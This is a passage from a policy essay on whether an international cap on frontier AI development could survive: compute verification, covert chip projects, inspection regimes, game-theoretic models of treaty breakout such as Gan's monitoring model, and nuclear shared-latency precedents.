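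The defector chooses when to break the agreement and can have its staff, data and code ready. Its rivals may have to bring back engineers who have taken other jobs, reclaim chips from customers and adapt old training code to newer hardware. These problems would be worst under a long halt like the one MIRI proposes, after which few people might remember how to manage a very large training run. Under Plan A, companies would keep training models up to a rising ceiling, so their teams would stay in practice.

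But Plan A would also leave everyone with far more chips. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought's Tom Davidson, estimates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while the deal holds software back. In the fastest of the earlier examples, AI researchers running on a million H100-equivalents improved software 32-fold in 2.4 months. With a hundred million, the same improvement would take less than a day if research sped up in proportion. It probably would not, but the example shows why Forethought warns that taking several days to detect a violation could be too long. Even if rivals destroyed its data centres partway through, the defector might already have copied its model weights and new algorithms elsewhere, giving it a head start in rebuilding.

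Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, acknowledged in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if the deal broke down, the resumed race might involve 10 or even 100 times as much compute as the race the deal had stopped.

Efforts to stop a defector may take effect too late. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, point out that the chip supply chain is fragile, so either the United States or China could slow the other's AI development with export controls. Export controls would help against a build-up lasting years, but a defector that needs only 9.5 months can use the chips it already has. Sabotage might work sooner, but with a greater risk of war.

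### Finding hidden chips

To detect a covert breakout, inspectors have to find undeclared chips and make sure nobody is misusing the declared ones. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips themselves instead of relying on a search for secret data centres, because new chips come from only a few factories, while secret sites may be small and scattered.

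Tracking chips starts with members declaring them and inspectors visiting the sites to count them. Cameras then show whether any leave. Inspectors could do this now if governments let them in. Later chips might report their own location by timing signals between themselves and several servers around the world, but this requires better security than current chips have.

Choussat and Khoja would require chip producers to hand over records of what they made and sold, so that inspectors could compare the total with the declared stock. If producers sold ten million chips and inspectors can find only 9.8 million, the other 200,000 might be in a secret data centre, but some may have broken and some records may be wrong. The gap is a reason to keep looking, but inspectors still have to confirm a breach.

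Satellite images and electricity use can narrow the search. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as one independent source of evidence among several. The images are most useful for large sites.

US export controls are a discouraging precedent. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing power and 4% of the world's. A treaty would give inspectors much better access than US officials had, but they would first have to find chips that are already missing from official records.

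People are another source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence among its six main methods of verification. All three could begin with relatively little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. Suppose 200 people know about a hidden project. If each has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 87%. If each has a 0.1% chance, the chance of exposure is 18% within one year and 63% within five. Nobody knows which per-person figure is closer for a secret AI project in an authoritarian state.

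Intelligence agencies can look for breaches without the other side's permission. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that they develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally. However, other members of the agreement may not believe the evidence if an agency refuses to reveal the source.

### Checking declared chips

Most chips would be in sites that inspectors already know about. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that members could declare. At these sites, inspectors have to establish what the chips are doing, preferably without learning a company's secrets.

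One approach is compute accounting, in which the operator records what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of the record as they can, and the operator must then show that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run. A low cap leaves more breakout time but requires far more precise accounting. For example, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. If inspectors verify 95% of its activity, the other 5% would be enough for a run of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well below a 10^26 limit but five times the MIRI limit of 10^24. To rule out a 10^24 run at this site, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the month's activity.

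Inspectors could check an operator's record by rerunning a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The table lists the six methods that Baker and colleagues describe, some of which would also help find hidden sites.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A log of what each chip did | Some exist for cybersecurity, but using them for verification raises unsolved problems |
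| Devices that tap the network | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Some could be added to existing chips, but the strongest need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work explains all the chips' activity | Could be added to existing sites, but the analysis is unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any kind of breach | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
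| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies in the official account | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Any kind of breach | Already in use for other treaties, with uncertain results |

The first three methods would give the most precise evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade them until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their methods might miss smaller projects that better algorithms had made dangerous.

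Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but a very slow connection to other chips. The group could still be used to answer customers' questions, because sending text requires little data transfer, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. They think operators could do this with small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code. But the limit would not stop a defector from using permitted models to do forbidden research.

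By most estimates, the technical methods could be ready in one to several years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years with a serious effort. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic about the basics. It concludes that inspectors could, already or in the near future, check the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and inference. Money seems to be a smaller obstacle than time. The Plan A team expects the first monitoring hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

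### Auditors inside the companies

Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, argue that governments don't need to wait for this technology. Under their proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question employees, examine equipment and read internal messages, code and records of computer use, but not change anything. AI agents would help them search the records. Much of the evidence already exists, because leading companies log experiments and computing jobs, and most also record employees' screens and keystrokes.

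Limits on training runs don't cover forbidden research done with permitted models, but this access would help inspectors detect it. Auditors could look at the jobs using the most compute and ask what they are for. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision.

The obvious drawback is that a rival government would learn the companies' trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that little would change, because employees move between companies and states can already bribe insiders or hack in. This is partly convincing, but theft takes time and may fail, whereas an auditor with full access could learn a new method on the day somebody tests it. If auditors pass on such methods, the country that is behind could also break out sooner.

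The proposal to put auditors inside AI companies cites the precedent of American and Russian inspectors counting warheads at each other's bases. Classifying research projects is harder than counting warheads, and two honest auditors could disagree about whether an experiment is safety work or a forbidden attempt to make models more capable. Auditors inside known companies would also see little of a secret government project, so the proposal still depends on finding hidden chips.

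### How Plan A's covert project would fare

In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China trace existing chips through customer records and move them to data centres that each side can audit. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, summarizes the project's estimates in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries could locate about 98.5% of existing chips, and a government that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project thinks there is less than a 10% chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and progress quickly enough to win.

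These figures do not obviously fit the scenario's story. One of its authors told a reader that the covert project there has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. That is 0.25%, a sixth of the share Alexander gives. A passage from the scenario's supplement on covert projects, which a reader quotes in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, explains much of the difference. It gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI compute that China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before the deal. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

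| Size of the covert project | H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 80% interval | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median estimate | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| Top of the 80% interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
| Every chip outside the 98.5% | 3 million | 1.5% |

The 98.5% figure is therefore probably a cautious one from the top of the range, while the scenario follows a project smaller than the median. The world's total would also grow between the start of 2029 and the start of the deal in 2030, so each project would be a smaller share of it.

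The claim that a covert project would take more than a decade to reach superintelligence depends on the project's size. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence, but one reader worked out that the covert project would not get there until about 2044. The author replied that the project would have far less compute. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would otherwise have gone to AI research, which is 200 times as many as the covert project has. If research slowed in proportion, a year's work would take 200 years, so the forecast must assume a much smaller slowdown. A slowdown equal to the square root of the compute ratio gives 14 years, which happens to match the forecast. By the same rule, a project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need about 8 years, and one with 3 million would need about 6. This rough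 check is much simpler than a forecast of AI progress, but it suggests that "more than a decade" may not hold for the larger projects in the table.

Even 6 years would leave rivals plenty of time if noticing, confirming, deciding and acting took 18 months. The estimate is more vulnerable to better algorithms. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, so a covert project could use their discoveries. One reader worried that it might also develop an architecture as efficient as the human brain. A single H100 is roughly as fast as the brain is thought to be, so 1.5 million of them would then be a lot of computing power. An author replied that the 1.5 million figure did not yet allow for the chance of detection, and that Plan A deliberately limits algorithmic progress and relies on more compute, which does not leak. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* adds that huge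 architectural improvements that work with little compute have been rare. Both replies are reasonable, but a decade is a long time to rely on such improvements staying rare. Plan A also says that its authors disagreed about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

Another objection, from a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, is that China could gain by signing the deal and running a secret project even if the project never won, because slowing America could be a goal in itself. But China would get the slowdown just by signing, and could lose it if the project came to light. The wish to slow a rival may therefore lead a country that is behind to join, and is a reason for it not to endanger the deal. It also means that joining is weak evidence of good faith. A government might still want a secret project as insurance in case its rival has one. Even a chance of success below 10% might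 not deter it if success meant a decisive lead and the penalty for being caught was mild.

### From suspicion to a response

Evidence of a covert breach will usually be ambiguous. Suppose governments think there is a 5% chance that a rival has a hidden project, and they have a monitoring method that raises an alarm in 80% of cases where such a project exists and 10% of cases where it does not. After one alarm, the chance of a hidden project is still only about 30%. If a second, independent method with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 77%. Using several independent methods can therefore make confirmation much faster, though some leaders would still hesitate to risk a war on a 77% chance.

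Baker and colleagues note that under nuclear non-proliferation rules, inspectors can presume that a state refusing to cooperate is hiding a violation. An AI treaty could make the refusal itself a breach. Governments could then act once inspectors showed that a building's owner had kept them out, without proof of what was inside.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even with verification, members would have to trust the initial declarations of compute, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. If they distrust any of these, they can argue about the evidence for months while a hidden project continues.

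Once members agree on the evidence, they still have to agree on what it means. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show that missiles are in the air. For AI, the equivalent warning might be a consensus among experts who often disagree. The critique also finds that Plan A has almost no procedure for settling disputes other than threatening to destroy each other's data centres. In one episode of the scenario, American and Chinese regulators disagree about whether a new training method is safe, and they settle the dispute only after the two presidents have threatened and shouted at each other by phone. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had considered more formal rules and would welcome a better design, but that even loose arrangements would improve on the present situation. That may be true, but under such arrangements the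 length of the response delay depends on the two leaders' temperaments.

Governments may also prefer not to find a breach. Declaring one could end an agreement that still restrains the other side in most respects, and restart a race both sides wanted to avoid. The leaders who negotiated the cap would have to admit it had failed. If the violation looks small, waiting for more evidence will nearly always seem sensible, and each delay can help the cheater. Kokotajlo hopes that under Plan A hundreds of American and Chinese officials would be in constant contact, as Allied staffs were during the Second World War. This could speed up the exchange of evidence, but the same officials would probably be among those most reluctant to see the agreement end.

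## When both sides prefer to keep the cap

Detection and a quick response protect a cap only while its members want to keep it. Each government compares staying under the cap, including the burden of inspections, with an open race and with its chance of winning by cheating. As breakout time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, and members may eventually abandon the cap even though both prefer it to a race.

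### The prisoner's dilemma

AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes US Vice President JD Vance giving the usual reason for not pausing. When an interviewer asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of AI became intolerable, Vance said he did not know, because China might continue.

Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each choose whether to pause or advance. The table shows one country's payoffs, with higher numbers being better.

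| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If its rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Each country therefore does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5 by both pausing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, reaches a similar result for the United States and China. In the single-round version of its model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

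Some writers think this is the wrong game. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the stag hunt instead, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. Changing the 3.2 in the table to 2.0 would make the game a stag hunt. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, argues that racing is not always the best strategy and that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest under certain conditions, but it leaves open whether those conditions hold today. Much of the disagreement is about how much a country would gain by advancing alone. People who expect advanced AI to escape its makers' control think the gain would be small, while people who expect it to bring lasting dominance think it would be large.

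### Why promises fail when power shifts

Two governments in a race could try to negotiate an end to it, since racing is expensive and dangerous for both. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why such bargains can fail even if neither side is hiding anything. Suppose a country is weak today but expects to be strong soon. To avoid a war now, it has to promise that for years to come its rival will get a good share of whatever they are disputing. Once it is strong it will want to renegotiate, and no court can hold it to the promise. The rival foresees this and may attack while it still has the advantage.

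In Powell's simplest case, with patient governments, the rival attacks if

shift in the chance of winning × share of the prize that survives a war > share that a war destroys

Suppose a war would destroy 20% of what the countries are disputing. If the weaker country's chance of winning is about to rise by 20 percentage points, the left side is 0.16 and a bargain is still possible. If it is about to rise by 30 points, the left side is 0.24 and the rival prefers to fight. A decisive lead in AI would be a very large shift, and a short breakout time would make it rapid.

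One remedy is to make the promise more believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and so give them less reason to attack first. A cap instead works by preventing the shift in power, though breakout time can still fall while everybody complies.

Powell also describes a war that starts because peace is too expensive. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war, even though he apparently thought deterrence would work. An AI cap could similarly end if inspections cost so much that both sides would rather race.

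### Inspections that reveal too much

If countries could see everything their rivals were building, secret arming would be pointless. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarizes a theory in which a government does not make a dangerous military investment if it knows its rivals would see the investment and attack, so peace prevails.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that countries seldom open themselves up in this way because an agreement has to meet two conflicting requirements. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that their government learns how to win a war or an arms race. If inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose a country's weaknesses, no deal is possible.

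Iraq, for example, had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections, but not armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

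AI is a difficult case by these standards. Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worse for capabilities that resemble civilian ones, that a country can produce quickly and at many sites, or that share a building with other secrets. AI has all of these features to some extent. They also find that a country that can arm faster needs closer monitoring, so inspections would have to become more intrusive as breakout times fall. But they expect fewer security problems where civilian companies own the sites, as is the case with the leading American AI developers.

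Coe and Vaynman's model implies that, without the conflict between transparency and security, a deal is always possible, even if one side can arm quickly and the other responds slowly. Perfect monitoring would reveal cheating immediately, and both sides would then be where they would have been without a deal. Under the basic condition for a cap, however, even instant detection can come too late. The two differ because the model assumes that complying leaves a country no weaker if the deal fails. A country that has obeyed an AI cap for years may be slow to restart, so it would be worse off after a breach than if it had never joined.

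### Why a six-month lead can last a year

The prisoner's dilemma above uses numbers from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), the most detailed attempt so far to connect breakout time with the incentive to keep a cap. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower that agree to stop improving their AI systems for 36 months. During the pause, both continue their safety research and their stocks of chips keep growing. The pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering. Without the pause, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

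Gan first considers how long a follower that cheats would need to catch up with a leader that has stopped. A follower that is six months behind and has been keeping pace would need more than six months, because much of its progress comes from diffusion, the spread of methods and knowledge from the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

Suppose the follower makes one month of progress per month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. Once it has closed half the gap, diffusion contributes only 0.4, so its speed has fallen to 0.6. Just before it catches up, it has almost nothing left to copy and its speed is close to 0.2. The first half of the gap takes it about 4 months and the second half about 8, or 12 in total. For a follower whose own research runs at a constant speed, the formula is

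catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is diffusion divided by the follower's own research when the leader stops. Here u is about 3.9 and δ about 0.13.

Gan's full model also lets research speed up as chips accumulate and AI systems improve. In that version, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share. Gan inferred it from the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, which are based on judgements by the AI Futures Project.

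If the leader paused alone, the follower would overtake it after 12 months. A mutual pause can last longer because neither side advances, but if the follower secretly breaks it, the same 12-month catch-up begins. Gan considers the breakout complete when the follower passes the leader's frozen systems.

### The price of deterrence

In Gan's game, both governments value survival at 1 and control over the future at 4. They share control equally unless one of them breaks out successfully and takes all of it. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The four payoffs follow:

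- C, both keep the cap: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- T, a breach that the rival does not answer in time: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- R, both race: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- S, waiting while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

The two countries agree on a level of monitoring, m, the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make if a breach were under way. Findings come at random. If inspectors make one within the response window, w, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only R. If they do not, the cheat gets T. The chance that a breach escapes detection for the whole window is e^(−mw), so a country has no reason to cheat if

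e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C

Rearranging this gives the least monitoring that deters a breach:

m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln((T − R) ÷ (C − R))

ξ (xi) measures how tempting a breach is. With Gan's payoffs, it is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. A window half as long requires twice as much monitoring.

Each country also has to pay for the monitoring, at a price of η (eta) per unit. It will refuse if the cap, after this cost, is worth less to it than a race. Consent therefore sets an upper limit:

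m ≤ (C − R) ÷ η

Gan sets η at 27, so the limit is 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings per month. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is long enough. The shortest window that works is the critical window:

critical window = ξ × η ÷ (C − R) = 0.383 × 27 ÷ 1.5 = 6.89 months

With a shorter window, inspectors could still deter a breach, but neither country would think the cap worth the cost.

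### How the window closes

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Gan's main example assumes that the leader can restart as soon as inspectors find a breach, so the response window is also 12 months, well above the critical window. The response window then shrinks even though both countries comply.

The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, so a follower that starts cheating a year into the pause does its own research twice as fast as it would have at the start. Catch-up time falls by less than half because diffusion does not speed up.

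| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Average time to a finding needed for deterrence | Cost of monitoring to each country | Would both pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 31 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 27 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 19 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months | 1.80 | No |

Each country gains 1.5 from having a cap instead of a race, so neither will give up more than that to keep the cap. The amount each must give up passes 1.5 at month 18.9, when catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. From then on, neither side supports the cap, although the leader is as far ahead as on the first day.

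This is a problem for any treaty with a fixed inspection standard. Inspectors who need ten months to find a breach are fast enough at the start of the pause, but a year in, the follower would overtake the leader before they found it. Gan suggests either tightening the standard over time or restarting earlier.

The date depends heavily on the price of monitoring and on the response delay.

| Price of monitoring | No response delay | One month | Two months |
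|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| Gan's main example | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double | Never | Never | Never |

At half the price with no delay, both countries support the cap until month 31.8, when the pause is so close to its scheduled end that a cheat could not catch up in the time left. At double the price, both would refuse the cap from the start. In the main example, each month of delay in responding shortens the period of support by about four months, because the delay uses up part of a window that is already shrinking. If deciding and acting took five months, as in the earlier illustration of an open breach, the window would be only 7 months on the first day, barely above the critical window.

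Members could also extend the cap by committing to equal amounts of safety research and letting inspectors verify it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, raising the follower's safety research to the leader's level cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third. Applying that reduction to the game's 10% risk raises the value of the cap from 2.5 to 2.6. This small increase makes a breach less tempting and makes both countries willing to pay more for monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, and the cap lasts until month 25.5. Gan finds that the benefit remains as long as verifying the safety research adds less than 27% to the price of monitoring.

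### How far to trust the dates

Gan calls the dates conditional boundaries rather than estimates of how long a treaty would last. The result that the window shrinks as compute grows is much more secure than the 18.9-month figure, which depends on payoffs Gan chose for illustration. For example, if control over the future were worth 8 instead of 4, the same formulas would give a critical window of 8.9 months, and support would end around month 11.

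The pace of compute growth matters about as much. If compute doubled every three months, support would end at month 10.9. Compute would probably grow more slowly under Plan A than in the main example. Forethought's estimate that compute would grow 100-fold between 2033 and 2040 implies a doubling about every 12 or 13 months. By a rough calculation, support for the cap would then last about three years, less than the five-year pause that Plan A schedules from 2035 to 2040.

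The model also assumes that the two countries would share control equally after a race, but a leader with a head start would probably expect more. If the leader would get 55%, the follower gains less from the cap and has more to gain from cheating, and support for the cap ends at month 10.8. At 60%, support ends at month 2.9. This fits the view in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, since a pause that freezes the gap comes close to doing that.

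The leader might also cheat. Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breach, but the leader is also gaining chips. If the follower's window starts at 12 months and shrinks as compute grows, support for the cap ends at month 12.4. Gan finds that similar rivals generally have less time than a clear leader and a distant follower.

The choice of end point, by contrast, may make the cap look more fragile than it is, because passing a rival's frozen systems is probably not yet a decisive lead. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader. Once ahead, however, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. Even if the leader does nothing until the pause ends at month 36, it reaches AI that surpasses human scientists at month 39.6, before the follower does. A breach by the follower is therefore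 dangerous in this model only if the follower can use a temporary lead, for example in a cyberattack.

Monitoring that is enough to deter a breach may also be less than governments would accept. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters a breach would take 31 months on average to find one, while the follower needs only 12 months to catch up, so a breach would succeed 68% of the time. The follower is still better off not cheating, because it would risk losing a cap worth 2.5 for the chance of a breakout worth 3.2, but that would do little to reassure a leader that suspects its rival of miscalculating. At Gan's price, both countries can afford this much monitoring, but cutting the chance of success to 10% would take six times as much and cost each country about 5.2, when neither will pay more than 1.5. Even if each spent the full 1.5, a breach on the first day would succeed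 about half the time.

Other simplifications could move the dates either way. The game covers a single round of decisions, but countries that expect to renew a cap many times have more reason to keep it. The game also leaves out false alarms by inspectors, which would make a real cap harder to maintain. Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, whereas Coe and Vaynman consider budgets negligible and worry about the secrets inspectors would learn. If a government also counts the loss of those secrets, the burden of monitoring could easily double, and at that level the cap never starts.

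### Whether restraint is rational

When monitoring is slightly above the minimum, a country does better by keeping the cap as long as its rival does, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. But a country that expects its rival to advance still does better by advancing too. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing course alone. Even under terms that could sustain a cap according to Gan's result, two governments that distrust each other might still race.

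Martin and Kelly's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Gan's model supports the weaker claim that the two countries are better off if both show restraint, but that without monitoring, each is still better off advancing, whatever the other does. The argument for restraint therefore depends on the claim in Martin and Kelly's second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) also holds that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained. In Gan's model, that confidence becomes harder to secure every month that compute grows.

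### When the danger is too great or too small

Monitoring deters cheating only if the other country would restart after cheating is detected. With the payoffs above it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But those payoffs assume a 40% risk of catastrophe, whereas in Gan's simulation of the same scenario, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time.

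At an 80% risk, restarting to win back half of the control is worth only 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, and the leader loses 0.6 more by restarting than by waiting, even before counting the extra danger. A leader that believes the risk is this high would rather let the follower overtake it than race. The follower can work this out too, so the threat to restart does not deter it, however good the inspectors are.

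At Gan's usual price of monitoring, both countries would therefore keep the cap only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the threat to restart becomes believable. Before then, members would need another way to punish a breach, such as sanctions or sabotage, which the model leaves out.

If AI development at full speed carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of the 75% Gan normally assumes, a race carries a 28% risk, and the threat to restart is believable from the first day. But the cap then prevents less harm, so the countries are willing to pay less for monitoring. They stop supporting the cap at month 0.1, or at month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

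These results depend on another uncertain assumption, that the first country to reach the most advanced AI ends the danger from the other's programme. Under this assumption, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7% risk of catastrophe. If the follower instead completes its development using its own weaker safety research, the risk is 79%, and a pause on the same terms would benefit both countries far less.

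## The case for shared latency in nuclear disarmament, and its critics

In Gan's model, a cap loses support once a cheat could overtake its rival too quickly for affordable monitoring to deter it. Supporters of nuclear disarmament have faced a similar problem since 1945, because nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build a bomb. Some of them have tried to use that knowledge to keep the peace, through what is called shared latency. If all the main rivals could rebuild nuclear weapons in about the same time, a country that broke a ban would have little to gain, because its rivals would soon be as well armed as it was.

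### A balance of plants

The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 used this reasoning to decide where an international authority should put dangerous nuclear plants. At the time the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons, with plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge. Other countries could only trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own. The report proposed that the authority run similar plants and keep similar stockpiles in other countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others could seize theirs. It estimated that a government would need at least a year after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war.

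The dangerous plants would also produce electricity, but the authority would have to place them for strategic reasons, even if other countries needed the power more. The balance would take years to create. The report assured Americans that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would be in a favourable position because it would still have its own plants. That assurance can only have encouraged the Soviet Union to continue its own bomb programme, which led to a successful test in 1949.

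### Deterrence without weapons

Jonathan Schell, an American writer and disarmament campaigner, revived the idea in *The Abolition* (1984). He thought earlier plans had failed because they seemed to require a world government, which hardly anyone wanted. He proposed that countries abolish nuclear weapons but keep deterrence, under a treaty that would let them prepare to make the weapons again, up to a defined state of readiness. If one country rearmed, the others would follow, and the world would return to something like the Cold War balance. "Factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint," Schell wrote, as quoted in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010), a long review of the idea by a former US nuclear non-proliferation official.

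The attraction of shared latency is that, with no weapons ready to launch, a false alarm or a leader's moment of anger could not start a nuclear war within minutes. In 1984, a reader defending Schell in The New York Review of Books summarized the hope as being able to rearm in about a month. The British scientist Solly Zuckerman, who had reviewed the book, replied that no country could rearm that quickly after getting rid of everything it had. The time needed depends on what a country keeps. A state with stored plutonium and trained bomb designers needs much less time than one that has to start by building a reactor.

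The American analyst Michael Mazarr described a milder version, which lets countries keep more, in *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (1995) and in a book he edited two years later. In the book, he proposed that countries partly dismantle their weapons, for example by removing warheads from missiles, and keep the components. They could then reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks.

US policy already includes some of this thinking. After the Cold War, the United States deployed fewer warheads but kept others in reserve in case relations with its rivals worsened. In its 2010 nuclear review, the Obama administration planned to replace part of that reserve with factories able to make new warheads. Ford considers this evidence that potential weapons can replace some real ones. However, slow factories are less of a problem for a country that still has hundreds of deployed warheads than for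 a country with none, which depends on its factories completely.

### What the argument requires

Under the basic condition for a cap, detection and response together must take less time than breakout. Shared latency cannot meet this condition if the only response is to rebuild weapons, because the others start later and need about as long as the violator. The violator therefore gets a head start:

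head start = detection delay + response delay − violator's rebuilding time

The response delay here is the time a rival needs to decide to rearm and then build its first weapon. If both countries rebuild equally fast, the violator's head start is just the time the rival takes to notice the breach and decide to rearm. Supporters of shared latency have to show that this head start is too short to win with.

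Suppose noticing and deciding take 30 days in total, and one violator needs 300 days to build its first weapon and 30 days for each one after that. A violator ten times as fast would need 30 days for its first weapon and 3 days for each one after that.

| Violator's rebuilding time | Rival's rebuilding time | Head start | Violator's weapons when the rival gets its first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 300 days | 30 days | 2 |
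| 300 days | 360 days | 90 days | 4 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 11 |
| 30 days | 36 days | 36 days | 13 |

Similar rebuilding times matter most when rebuilding is slow. A rival that needs 20% longer than the violator loses another 60 days in the slow case but only 6 in the fast one. Prompt detection matters most when rebuilding is fast, because the violator can then make 11 weapons during a 30-day head start, compared with 2 in the slow case.

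The violator gains little from those weapons if the rival's laboratories, stores and factories survive an attack, because the rival will soon be armed as well. But if the attack destroys them, a head start of a few weeks becomes a lasting monopoly. Schell therefore insisted that the capacity to rearm had to survive a first strike.

Even if all this is true, governments also have to believe it. Acton (2016) examines when countries would have little incentive to rearm just because they feared an adversary might. Most criticism of shared latency is about that fear.

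### Every crisis a race

The best-known critic is the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he complained that supporters of abolition had hardly considered what would happen in a major war. There were no nuclear weapons in 1939, yet the United States invented, built and used them before the war ended. A country that once had them could rebuild them much faster. Schelling guessed that India might need a few weeks or less, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies.

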